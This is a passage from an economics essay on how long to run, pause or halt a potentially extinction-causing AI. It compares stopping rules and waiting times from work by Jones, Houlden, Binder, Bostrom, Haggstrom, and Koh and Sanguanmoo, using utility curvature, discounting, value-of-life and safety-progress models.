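An AI's danger can also be fixed at adoption but appear only later. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes an AI that seems safe for fifty years and then causes extinction because people can no longer correct its goals. At a 3% discount rate, the fifty-year delay makes the acceptable probability of extinction about 4.5 times higher, since the planner gives less weight to distant losses. The choice is still all-or-nothing because people lose the chance to avoid the danger when they adopt the AI, even though fifty safe years would look like evidence of a low yearly hazard.

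## A short run or decades: what more growth is worth

Two planners can agree on the growth rate, the hazard and the possibility of halting the AI, and still disagree about whether to run it for 4.5 years or 40, because they disagree about how much further growth helps people who are already well off. They may also disagree about whether growth is the main thing the AI provides.

The case for a short run is that richer people have more to lose. If γ is 2 and American consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 26 times today's annual consumption. A gamble that is worth taking today can therefore stop being worth taking as people get richer, even if its odds stay the same.

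### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones made this argument about technology in general before he applied it to AI. Jones (2010), an early draft of *Life and Growth*, recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Had that war killed a large part of the world's population, the previous thirty years of innovation would not have seemed worth it. Jones compares growth to Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea makes people richer, but a very few might kill large numbers of them, and a society has to decide whether it will ever be rich enough to stop pursuing new ideas.

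The simplest version of the model is in the 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013). Each generation lives for one period and makes one choice. If it does no research, its consumption stays at c. If it does research, its consumption rises by a fraction ḡ with probability 1 − π, and with probability π a disaster kills it. For small gains, research is worthwhile as long as

ḡ > π/(1 − π) × v(c).

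With a 10% gain and a 1% chance of disaster, generations keep playing until v, the value of a year of life, reaches 9.9 years of consumption. The AI planner with the same odds stops when v reaches 10. If γ is 1 or more, v rises as each generation starts richer than the last, so some generation eventually stops. These generations care only about themselves, so their reason to stop doesn't depend on concern for descendants.

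The 2010 draft lets society choose how fast to grow, much as a driver chooses a speed. People live for two periods. They consume c₀ when young and c = c₀(1 + g) when old, if they survive. Faster growth raises the death rate, which is k·g, so k measures how much mortality comes with each unit of growth. (Jones writes δ for k.) Expected lifetime utility is

U = u(c₀) + exp(−kg) × u(c).

A little more growth adds c₀·u′(c) to utility in old age, and the extra mortality takes away k·u(c). People choose the growth rate at which the two are equal, and rearranging gives

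(1 + g) × v(c) = 1/k.

The right-hand side is constant, so a generation that starts out richer, and so has a higher v, has to choose a lower g to keep the two sides equal. Growth ends at the steady state, where g is zero and v(c*) = 1/k.

This is an earlier form of the AI stopping rule. An AI with 10% growth and a 1% hazard has a k of 0.1, so 1/k is 10, the same as the benefit-cost ratio g/δ. If γ = 2 and v is 6 today, consumption settles 57% above its starting level, which is also where the AI planner stops. But when the equation is solved one generation at a time, the first generation chooses to grow by 27%, the next by 12%, then 5.5% and 2.6%, whereas the AI planner runs at full speed until it stops.

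A society can ease off in this way only if slower growth is safer. The 2011 version of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2011) considers a death rate proportional to g^θ, with θ above 1, so that halving the growth rate more than halves the death rate. Growth then still slows towards zero, but consumption keeps rising without limit. Jones calls the prediction of constant consumption "somewhat fragile" and is more confident in the slowdown. Something similar could apply to AI. If θ were 2, running the AI at half speed would give 5% growth at a hazard of 0.25%, and the benefit-cost ratio would double to 20. A planner with that option would slow the AI down well before halting it.

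With γ below 1, people never stop. In Jones's example, γ is ½, k is 0.1 and ū is zero, and each generation multiplies its consumption by five. The formula for survival implies that about a third of each generation dies as a result. If people die in separate accidents, society continues with shorter lives. If everyone shares a single risk of extinction, the economy grows exponentially until humanity is wiped out, which is certain to happen eventually.

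These simple models leave out research that makes people safer. The 2013 draft adds research into life-saving technologies such as medicines and seat belts. Mortality falls by β percent when people buy 1% more of these goods. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of each life rises faster than the number of avoidable deaths falls, and scientists and workers keep moving into life-saving work. Growth in ordinary consumption slows but doesn't stop, and GDP as a whole grows as fast as it could have. In Jones's calibrations, ordinary consumption grows at between 33% and 79% of its feasible rate. The published version of *Life and Growth* (2016) still concludes that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible one, and in some cases zero.

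So a rich society, because it places a high value on life, should take fewer risks to get more goods and should want its technology to lengthen lives. An AI that could lengthen lives might be worth running for much longer.

### Longer lives and more people

Logarithmic utility is one reason to run the AI for a long time, but it only postpones the stop. Health gives a different kind of reason, because lower mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones points out, "in the same units", lives saved or lost. The value of higher consumption depends on a utility function that may have a ceiling, but that ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life.

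Extra people enter the stopping rule in the simplest way. Suppose that running the AI makes the population grow at rate n, and that growth in numbers ends with the halt. After T years there are N·exp(nT) people if humanity survives, so expected welfare is

W(T) = exp(−δT) × (N·exp(nT)/ρ) × u(c) = exp(−(δ − n)T) × (N/ρ) × u(c).

This is the original problem with δ − n in place of δ, which gives Houlden's rule, v(c*) = g/(δ − n). With 10% growth, a 1% hazard and n = 0.5%, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption instead of 10. If γ is 2, consumption has to triple, because c* = (20 + 1)/7 = 3, and the run lengthens from 4.5 years to 11. A hazard of 0.5% in the original problem gives a run of the same length with a total risk of 5.3%, but here the hazard is still 1%, so the total risk is 10.4%. With logarithmic utility, the run lasts 140 years and the total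 risk is 75%.

If n reaches δ, the planner never stops. When n and δ are both 1%, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred years, and if it does, the population will be 2.7 times as large. The expected population stays at its starting level even as the chance of survival falls towards zero. The planner accepts near-certain extinction because a small chance of an enormous population makes up for it. Someone who doesn't think creating new people can compensate for killing existing ones should set n to zero.

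The benefit of longer lives for people who already exist is harder to dismiss. In Jones's model of all-or-nothing adoption, the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking rises sharply if the AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature | Cutoff with faster growth only | Cutoff with faster growth and half the mortality |
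|---|---|---|
| γ near 1 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from lower mortality. If the AI halved mortality but growth stayed at 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would still be 25.8%. At a 1% discount rate, a person with a 1% chance of dying each year can expect 50 discounted years of life, and halving that chance raises this to 67. Utility from consumption can never rise by more than a sixth when γ is 2, so no increase in wealth can be worth as much as a one-third increase in discounted years of life. Because most of the added years are far away, raising the discount rate to 3% lowers the cutoff from 29% to about 18%.

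Jones gives cutoffs rather than run times for this case, but the duration model allows a similar calculation if medical advances remain after the halt. Age-adjusted American mortality fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007. Suppose the AI makes it fall five times as fast, at 6% a year, to match the fivefold increase in economic growth. With γ = 2, a 1% hazard and a 1% discount rate, the best run is then about 28 years, at a total risk of 25%. Life expectancy would by then be around 550 years, which may be more than medicine can achieve. If medicine can at most halve mortality, the planner halts once it has done so, after 11.6 years, at a total risk of 11%. In both cases, a planner whose utility has a ceiling runs the AI for much longer than 4.5 years.

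The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year, so longer lives raise the total only by making the population larger. If families had fewer children as lives lengthened, and the population grew no faster than before, the total would be the same with 200-year lives as with 100-year lives, and the cutoff for γ = 2 would drop back to 4.9%. Jones gives an example meant to show that his result doesn't need permanently faster population growth. In it, a fixed number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespan justifies up to a 50% risk of extinction, but it also doubles the population.

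The calculation makes more sense from the point of view of people alive today. Jones's formula also describes someone who cares only about their own life, discounts it at 1% a year and faces a 1% chance of dying each year. For that person, a 29% risk is worth taking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise reasons from the remaining lifespans of existing people. The two viewpoints give different answers when the planner hardly discounts the future. Jones considers an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, and he lowers the discount rate before mortality to −0.45%, low enough to make the future enormously valuable. With γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7% to 3% if the AI doesn't improve health, because there is more to lose. If the AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Jones calls this rise the surprise in his results, and it comes from the ever larger future population that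 lower mortality produces.

### How fast the value of life rises

Without health gains, the length of the run depends mainly on γ. Jones favours values above 1. His 2013 draft cites research on asset prices and labour supply in which values above 1.5 are common, but also studies of how people shift spending over time that point to values below 1. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), a newer review of 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, casts doubt on the higher values. It finds that modellers tend to assume higher values than researchers estimate, and that the published estimates are themselves too high because striking results are more likely to be published. After correcting for this, it puts the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. In Jones's model, a γ of 1 means a run of 40 years and a γ of 7 means ten months.

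Most of these studies look at how people handle risks to their money. The AI planner faces no such risk, because consumption is certain if humanity survives. How long to run the AI depends on how quickly life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and there is direct evidence on that. In money terms, a year of life is worth v(c) × c, which equals u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, this amount rises by γ + 1/v per cent, a figure economists call the income elasticity of the value of life. With v at 6, logarithmic utility (γ = 1) predicts an elasticity of 1.17, and γ = 2 predicts 2.17.

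For an intermediate γ of 1.5, ū has to be 8 for v to equal 6 today. The target is then c* = [(10 + 2)/8]² = 2.25. Reaching it takes 8.1 years of 10% growth and involves a total risk of 8%. The table repeats this calculation for other values of γ.

| Curvature | Income elasticity today | Best run, δ = 1% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.83 | 1.0 | never halts | – |
| γ = 1 | 1.17 | 40 years | 33% |
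| γ = 1.1 | 1.27 | 22 years | 20% |
| γ = 1.33 | 1.5 | 11 years | 10% |
| γ = 1.5 | 1.67 | 8 years | 8% |
| γ = 2 | 2.17 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 3.17 | 2.4 years | 2% |

In the first row, the value of life rises exactly in step with income, so a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. That value never reaches 10, the level at which the planner would stop.

That is close to the central estimate. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* draws on 3,870 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 49 countries. Most of its results put the income elasticity at 1 or slightly above, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5. Even at 1.5, Jones's model gives a run of 11 years. The elasticity may be lower in the United States. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 there and just above 1 in other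 countries.

But these figures come largely from comparing countries, and the planner needs to know how the value of life changes as one society gets richer. There is little evidence on this. In 2013, Jones relied on two studies in which the value of life rose about twice as fast as income, which would support a γ of around 2. One of them, by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, used American wages from 1940 to 1980 and implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0. Later work by James Hammitt, who co-wrote the other, found elasticities of 2 to 5 in Taiwanese wage data, but only 0.65 to 0.91 after accounting for workers choosing how dangerous a job to take. The OECD also reports an elasticity of 3 from Chinese surveys eleven years apart and 0.77 from Czech surveys five years apart. People may have become more cautious in those years for reasons unrelated to income, which would distort the estimates. The OECD's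 own estimate from changes within countries has a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, which is too wide to help.

Spending patterns fit a higher γ better. The share of American research spending that goes to health rose from about 7% in 1960 to 25% in 2007, and medical equipment and drugs rose from 4% of American patents in 1963 to 13% in 1999. Health spending also grew as a share of GDP in all 16 rich countries with figures for both 1971 and 2010. *Life and Growth* predicts these trends if γ is above roughly 1.3. Jones admits that other things could have raised health spending, which in turn raised health research. He also cites a study of the American South in which hospital spending rose by only 0.7% when local income rose by 1%, though he doubts that temporary, local changes in income are a good test.

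This evidence doesn't establish the 4.5-year run, because a γ between 1 and 1.5 fits it at least as well as a γ of 2 and implies a run of 8 to 40 years. But to justify a 4.5-year run, we only need to know how people value life when they are 57% richer, and some countries have become that much richer within a generation. A 40-year run depends on the same pattern holding at 55 times today's consumption, which nobody has experienced.

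The planner doesn't need to know γ in advance, since it doesn't affect whether to start. The planner could switch the AI on, measure the value of life as people get richer, and stop when that value reaches ten times annual consumption. But with γ = 2 the planner would need an answer within five years, and economists have disagreed for decades about how the value of life changes as people get richer.

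### Rich and poor

If v rises with consumption, people with different standards of living will want to run the same AI for different lengths of time. Suppose γ = 2 and the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year. At a hazard of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would run it for about eleven years, and anyone who consumes over 57% more than the average would not run it at all. At a hazard of 2%, someone at the average would not run it, but someone at half the average would still run it for about five years.

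This is because the poorer person gains more from each doubling of consumption and, in the model, has a less valuable life to lose. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare chooses a run of intermediate length. If half the people consume half the average and the other half consume one and a half times the average, the best run is 7.4 years, compared with 4.5 in an equal society with the same average. Inequality therefore favors a longer run, provided the poor share in the gains. If most of the growth went to people who are already rich, the poor would be taking the same risk for a much smaller gain.

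The model gives strange results at low incomes. In *Life and Growth*, Jones notes that utility is negative below some level of consumption, so that people would prefer death, and he sets this aside because the level is very low. With the numbers from his AI paper, it isn't low. If γ is 2, the level is about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, and if γ is 3 it is about $11,000. Billions of people consume less than that and plainly want to live. These versions of the model can't describe the world's poor, although rich and poor disagree most in them.

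Logarithmic utility avoids the problem because the level is then only about $100 a year. Someone with a fiftieth of American consumption, roughly that of people in the least developed countries, has a v of 2.1. They would accept a hazard of up to 4.8%, and at a hazard of 1% they would want a run of 79 years instead of 40.

All of this depends on the same disputed elasticity. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to assume an elasticity of 1, which makes the value of life proportional to income. It gives $8.5 million for an American life and $2.7 million as the world average. If the elasticity is 1, a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption everywhere, and rich and poor should agree about how long to run the AI. The OECD also suggests testing an elasticity of 1.5 when extrapolating to poorer countries and 0.5 among richer ones.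 With those elasticities, poor people would accept more risk than people on middle incomes, but the very rich would not be the most cautious.

### One extinction or many separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. *Life and Growth* took a similar approach earlier. Its death rate can represent either scattered accidents or a single catastrophe, and the equations are the same in both cases.

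For one person making plans, individual mortality and extinction risk are alike. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) combines them in a single model, starting from the fact that either one alone gives people a reason to discount the future at a constant rate. Someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying in an accident and a 1% yearly chance of dying with everyone else has about a 2% chance of dying each year, and how that total is split doesn't change how long they can expect to live.

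For humanity as a whole the mix matters, because births can make up for separate deaths but not for extinction. Suppose 10% of people die and later births close 2% of the remaining gap each year. The world loses 5% of its future welfare with a 2% discount rate, and less than 0.5% with a 0.1% rate. A 10% chance of extinction reduces expected future welfare by 10% at any discount rate.

The comparison weakens the case for accepting extinction risk in return for better health. If births would have replaced many of the people medicine saves, lower mortality adds less to the future than Jones assumes in calculating the cutoffs. But this doesn't shorten the run in Jones's base model, because the value of the future cancels out of the stopping rule.

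Some people think extinction is worse than the deaths alone, for example because it would also end everything humanity has built or might have gone on to do. If we count it as 50% worse at today's standard of living, and the extra loss stays fixed as people get richer, the best run becomes much shorter. At a 1% hazard, it falls from 40 years to 10 with logarithmic utility, and from 4.5 years to about one with γ = 2. If extinction is two-thirds worse, the planner never starts the AI, whatever γ is. A fairly modest extra dislike of extinction therefore matters as much as the dispute over the curvature of utility.

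A defender of Jones's approach can reply by questioning whom the planner's caution benefits. With logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard, running the AI for 40 years raises each person's expected welfare by 11.7%. A planner who leaves the AI off because they count extinction as two-thirds worse than the deaths it involves turns down a gamble that every one of those people would take if they considered only their own life.

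## The case for waiting before the AI is run

So far the planner has had to either start the AI now or never run it. But safety research may lower the hazard below 1% a year, in which case the planner can wait and run a safer AI. The start date may then matter as much as the run time.

In Jones's duration model, a very small reduction in the hazard is enough to justify waiting. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% hazard, a run of the best length raises expected welfare by 1.4%. At a 2% discount rate, delaying the run by a year loses about 2% of that gain, or 0.03% of welfare. The run carries a total risk of about 4.5%, so reducing the hazard by a hundredth of its level saves about 0.045% of welfare. A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if the hazard falls by more than 0.6% of its level in that time, from 1% to below 0.994%. This threshold is almost the same with γ = 1 and γ = 3.

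Suppose the hazard falls by 10% a year. With γ = 2, the planner waits about 25 years, until the hazard is 0.08%, and then runs the AI for 29 years at a total risk of 2.3%. Expected welfare rises by almost 8%, compared with 1.4% from starting at once. With logarithmic utility, the model has no optimal starting date. The gain from a safer AI keeps growing faster than the 2% discount rate, so it is always better to wait another year, and the planner never starts.

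These calculations make waiting look cheap because nothing bad happens in the meantime. In reality other dangers continue and people go on dying.

### How safe is safe enough

Binder's very simple 2021 model includes dangers other than AI. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), it compares the background risk that builds up during a wait with the one-off risk of launching the AI. The planner cares only about the chance that humanity survives. If the AI is safe, it protects humanity from all other dangers, and if not, everyone dies.

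Let b be the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, and let p(t) be the chance that an AI launched in year t is safe. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so the chance of success is

P(t) = exp(−bt) × p(t).

Differentiating gives

dP/dt = exp(−bt) × [p′(t) − b·p(t)].

Waiting helps as long as p′/p, the proportional gain in safety, is greater than b, the background extinction rate. The planner launches when p′/p has fallen to b.

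To turn this into an acceptable risk, suppose the risk at launch, r = 1 − p, shrinks at a steady rate k. Then p′ = k·r, and the condition k·r/(1 − r) = b gives

r* = b/(b + k).

With 10% yearly improvement and a 0.1% background risk, r* is 0.1/10.1, or just under 1%. The initial risk affects only the length of the wait. If the initial risk is 20%, reducing it to 1% takes 30 years, during which humanity has a 3% chance of dying out from something else. The overall chance of success is 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch.

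If the background risk of extinction never goes away, the planner eventually launches the AI, however dangerous it remains. With a background risk of b per year, humanity survives a wait of t years with probability exp(−bt), so the chance of success after waiting can't be higher than that. If b is 0.1% and an AI launched today has a 50% chance of being safe, waiting more than 693 years must be worse than launching now.

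The 1% figure depends on two rates that nobody has measured. The acceptable risk rises to 9% if either safety improves by 1% a year instead of 10%, or the background risk is 1% a year. A government that thinks mainly of its own survival might well use a background risk that high, since a war could destroy it without wiping out humanity. It would then launch at nine times the risk that humanity as a whole should accept.

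### Pausing first and halting later

In Binder's model, people launch the AI once and can't take it back. Houlden's extension of Jones's model includes both a pause before the run and a halt after it. In this extension, growth and risk build up year by year. Consumption grows at 2% a year while the AI is off and 30% while it is on, and the hazard is 1% before any pause.

Houlden first considers a six-month pause that lowers the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The planner then runs the AI for longer, because it is safer. He finds that the pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety, with losses of around 0.4%.

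Those losses are hard to reproduce. With γ = 2 and a 4% discount rate, a calculation from his stated assumptions gives a gain of 0.2% if the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9%, and a gain of 0.05% if the hazard falls only to 0.95%. It isn't clear why his figures differ.

Next, Houlden lets the planner choose the length of the pause. The hazard falls exponentially by 10% or 20% a year while the AI is off, then stays constant once the AI is turned on. With utility close to logarithmic and a 10% yearly fall, the best pause is five years, which brings the hazard down to 0.6%. With a lower discount rate, it is thirteen years, which brings the hazard down to 0.27%. With higher curvature, the best pause in his table is zero.

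In August 2025, Houlden added a correction. An error in the code behind that table had made it select a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. He left the table unchanged and linked to new code, which finds worthwhile pauses missing from the table.

The correction matters because the original table suggested that people whose utility has a ceiling should never pause. With γ = 2, a 4% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall, the best pause is about five years. The AI then runs for 4.7 years instead of 3.4, and total risk falls from 3.3% to 2.8%, but expected welfare rises by only about 0.24%. This pause is much shorter than the 25 years in Jones's duration model because a higher discount rate and 30% growth under AI increase the welfare lost by waiting.

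Houlden also points out that a pause makes AI safer only if people use it to do safety work. Jones has estimated how much to spend on that work when the one-off extinction risk is between 0 and 2%. The best amount averages about 8% of GDP over ten million simulations, even if people care only about themselves. It is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk is too small or money does too little to reduce it. Jones lists slowing down to invest in safety research as one possible strategy.

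### Waiting when people are mortal

Binder's planner loses little by waiting thirty years, because humanity will very probably still exist then. Bostrom leaves out future generations and asks which launch date would be best for people alive today, many of whom will be dead in thirty years.

He gives existing people an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy as long as

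(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. This astonishing number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so he goes on to ask how long people should wait. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400, or 0.07%, after a successful one. The risk at launch starts at r₀ and shrinks at rate k. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

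E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − r₀·exp(−kt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time people live during the wait. The second is the time they live after the launch, multiplied by their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is nearly Binder's rule, with individual deaths in place of extinction from other causes. If safety improves by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 19% instead of 1%, because each year of waiting now carries a 2.5% chance of dying instead of a 0.1% chance of extinction.

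The table gives waiting times calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

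Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because the AI soon becomes safe enough if progress is fast, and waiting achieves too little if it is slow. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its level a year, it is 49.5% after a year, so waiting saves half a per cent of people from the AI. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. The longest wait for a 50% starting risk is 9.6 years, when safety improves by 7% or 8% a year.

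Bostrom then adds other considerations, which change the waits but do not make them very long. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if it is a million times as good, people should wait about 3.6 years, since they can enjoy it only if they survive the launch.

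These waits are too short because they assume a death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the 9.4-year wait becomes 20 years. The best wait is probably between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older.

### A short pause at the end

Safety probably won't improve at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that until the AI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He assumes that progress will then be very fast for several weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then go through a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

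With this pattern, the best time to pause is after building the AI and before releasing it widely. The pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios people should even hurry through the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner.

Bostrom's recommendation to hurry depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes and has not measured. His model also puts all the danger at the launch. If an AI can do serious harm during testing, people who rush to build it face the danger earlier, and the late pause is less safe than it looks.

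Bostrom himself warns that pauses can go wrong. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. Computer hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly once it ends. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban, or leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

### The objection that other people count too

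Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* calls Bostrom's case for rushing ahead "abhorrent", although Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. He cares about future generations, which Bostrom's paper leaves out. The paper also measures what is good for people mainly by their own well-being, although most people want other things too. Haggstrom thinks that ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life.

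Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, existing people maximize their life expectancy, at about 910 years, by waiting 9.4 years. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations would let them wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Replying to critics online, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. Several of his earlier papers worked out the implications of the opposite view, which counts all possible future people. He also argued that governments in practice focus much more on their living citizens than on people in the far future.

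Haggstrom expected a defence like this and doesn't accept it. He calls it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. But he also says, without repeating the condition about existing people, that the right comparison is surgery, not Russian roulette, so a reader could easily take the 97% as his advice.

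Haggstrom also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weak here because patients decide on their own operations, while a launch exposes everyone to the risk, including people who refused.

Averaging life expectancy over everyone can also favor an AI that kills most people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the share of people who die. An AI that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% 1,400 years each would then count as slightly better than no AI, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Later versions of his model, which give less weight to each extra year of an already long life, lead to more cautious conclusions.

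People might also live longer without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would strengthen the case for waiting. He says that if we knew medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. That wait would harm existing people no more than a wait of under ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, so his main results leave out what may be the best alternative to an early launch.

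### What survival reveals about the hazard

All of these models assume that the planner knows how dangerous the AI is. Suppose instead that the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8% a year, so that the expected hazard is 1%, as in the standard example. If people run the AI for 40 years and survive, they should become more optimistic, because the chance of surviving that long is 92% with the lower hazard and only 49% with the higher one. The odds are then about 65 to 35 in favour of the lower hazard, and the expected hazard falls to 0.75%.

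That is a small change for 40 years of evidence, because humanity would survive that long about half the time even with the more dangerous AI. After four and a half years, the expected hazard is still 0.97%. In Jones's duration model, a planner with γ = 2 who takes this learning into account runs the AI for 4.8 years instead of 4.5. With logarithmic utility, the best run lengthens from 40 years to about 435. Surviving that long would almost rule out the higher hazard, but humanity has less than a one-in-four chance of doing so.

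A long wait before starting the AI could be worthwhile if people can learn about the hazard from research, since surviving while the AI is off teaches them nothing about it. Suppose research could show whether the hazard is 1.8% or 0.2%. The planner with γ = 2 would leave the AI off if the hazard was 1.8% and run it for 20 years if it was 0.2%. With a 2% discount rate, it would be worth waiting up to about 60 years for the answer.

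Real tests will be less conclusive. In one version of Bostrom's model, the planner starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals the risk at that point. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help because the planner can launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures, which isn't possible with a launch date chosen in advance.

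### Learning by waiting and learning by running

Whether to pause depends partly on whether people can learn about the danger without using the AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning that comes with time from learning that comes from using a technology on a larger scale. Waiting delays the benefits, but scaling up may commit society to a harmful technology.

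*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology whose risks society learns about over time, while different sectors of the economy decide whether to adopt it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In Jones's model, by contrast, faster growth makes the AI more worth running, because the hazard doesn't depend on how productive the AI is.

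Gans (2024) also looks for the best rate of adoption when harms are uncertain, but in his model people learn about the harms by using the technology, which weakens the case for a pause. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy article on his work, argues that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it, and that otherwise they should keep adopting the technology unless they are very worried.

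Extinction is especially worrying because nobody would be left to learn from it. When an AI spreads misinformation, people can see the damage and correct it. Running an AI that could cause extinction teaches people enough to act on only if smaller failures come first, and some AIs might not give that warning.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn in both ways. A technology is either good or bad, and a firm decides how far to scale it up in each period. The firm can't scale back down, so it can't halt the technology as in Jones's model. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

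The proposed solution is a speed limit that changes as evidence comes in. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology given what it knows, and makes that the maximum. Below the limit, the firm chooses how far to scale and pays no tax. This works because the firm is less cautious than the regulator. If the firm goes slower than the limit, it has probably seen bad news or sees value in waiting for more evidence, and society would want it to slow down too.

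They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result across everything the firm might know and every way its interests might differ from society's. Among the rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The limit can also allow time for safety work. In an extension of the model, a bad technology may turn into a good one while society waits, though this becomes harder the further the firm has scaled it up.

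The proof covers a single firm, so it doesn't deal with rival laboratories. It also doesn't determine where the limit should be, which depends on what the regulator believes about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which haven't caused significant harm. This argument is reasonable for ordinary harms but much weaker for extinction. In the example with two possible hazards, three safe years lower the expected hazard only from 1% to 0.98%.

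## Growth without AI, and danger that outlasts the halt

Jones's duration model assumes that after a halt, consumption never grows again and the danger disappears completely. Neither assumption is likely to hold. American incomes grew by about 2% a year for 150 years without advanced AI, and a halt might leave copies of the AI in circulation, along with people who know how to rebuild it. Growth without the AI shortens the optimal run, while lasting danger lengthens it. Either effect can overturn the base results of 40 years under logarithmic utility and 4.5 years with γ = 2.

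### The same rule, year by year

In the base model, all the growth and risk also arrive on the first day. To model them building up over time, let W(c) be a person's total welfare from the moment the AI is halted at consumption c, discounted at rate ρ. If consumption stays at c forever, W(c) = u(c)/ρ.

Suppose the planner runs the AI for one more short stretch of time, dt, before halting. People enjoy the same welfare during dt either way. But consumption rises by g·c·dt, which makes the halted world worth g·c·W′(c)·dt more. There is also a chance δ·dt of losing that world, which is worth W(c). The planner stops when the two are equal:

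g·c·W′(c) = δ·W(c).

With W(c) = u(c)/ρ, the discount rate cancels, so the rule is still v(c*) = g/δ and the best runs are still 40 and 4.5 years. The gain is a little smaller because people have to wait for the growth. At a 2% discount rate, the 40-year run raises expected welfare by 9.3% instead of 11.7%.

### When the economy grows anyway

Now let consumption grow at the outside rate g₀ whenever the AI is off. A year of running the AI then adds only g − g₀ to growth, and the world after a halt is worth more because it keeps getting richer. The planner stops when

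δ·W(c) = (g − g₀)·c·W′(c).

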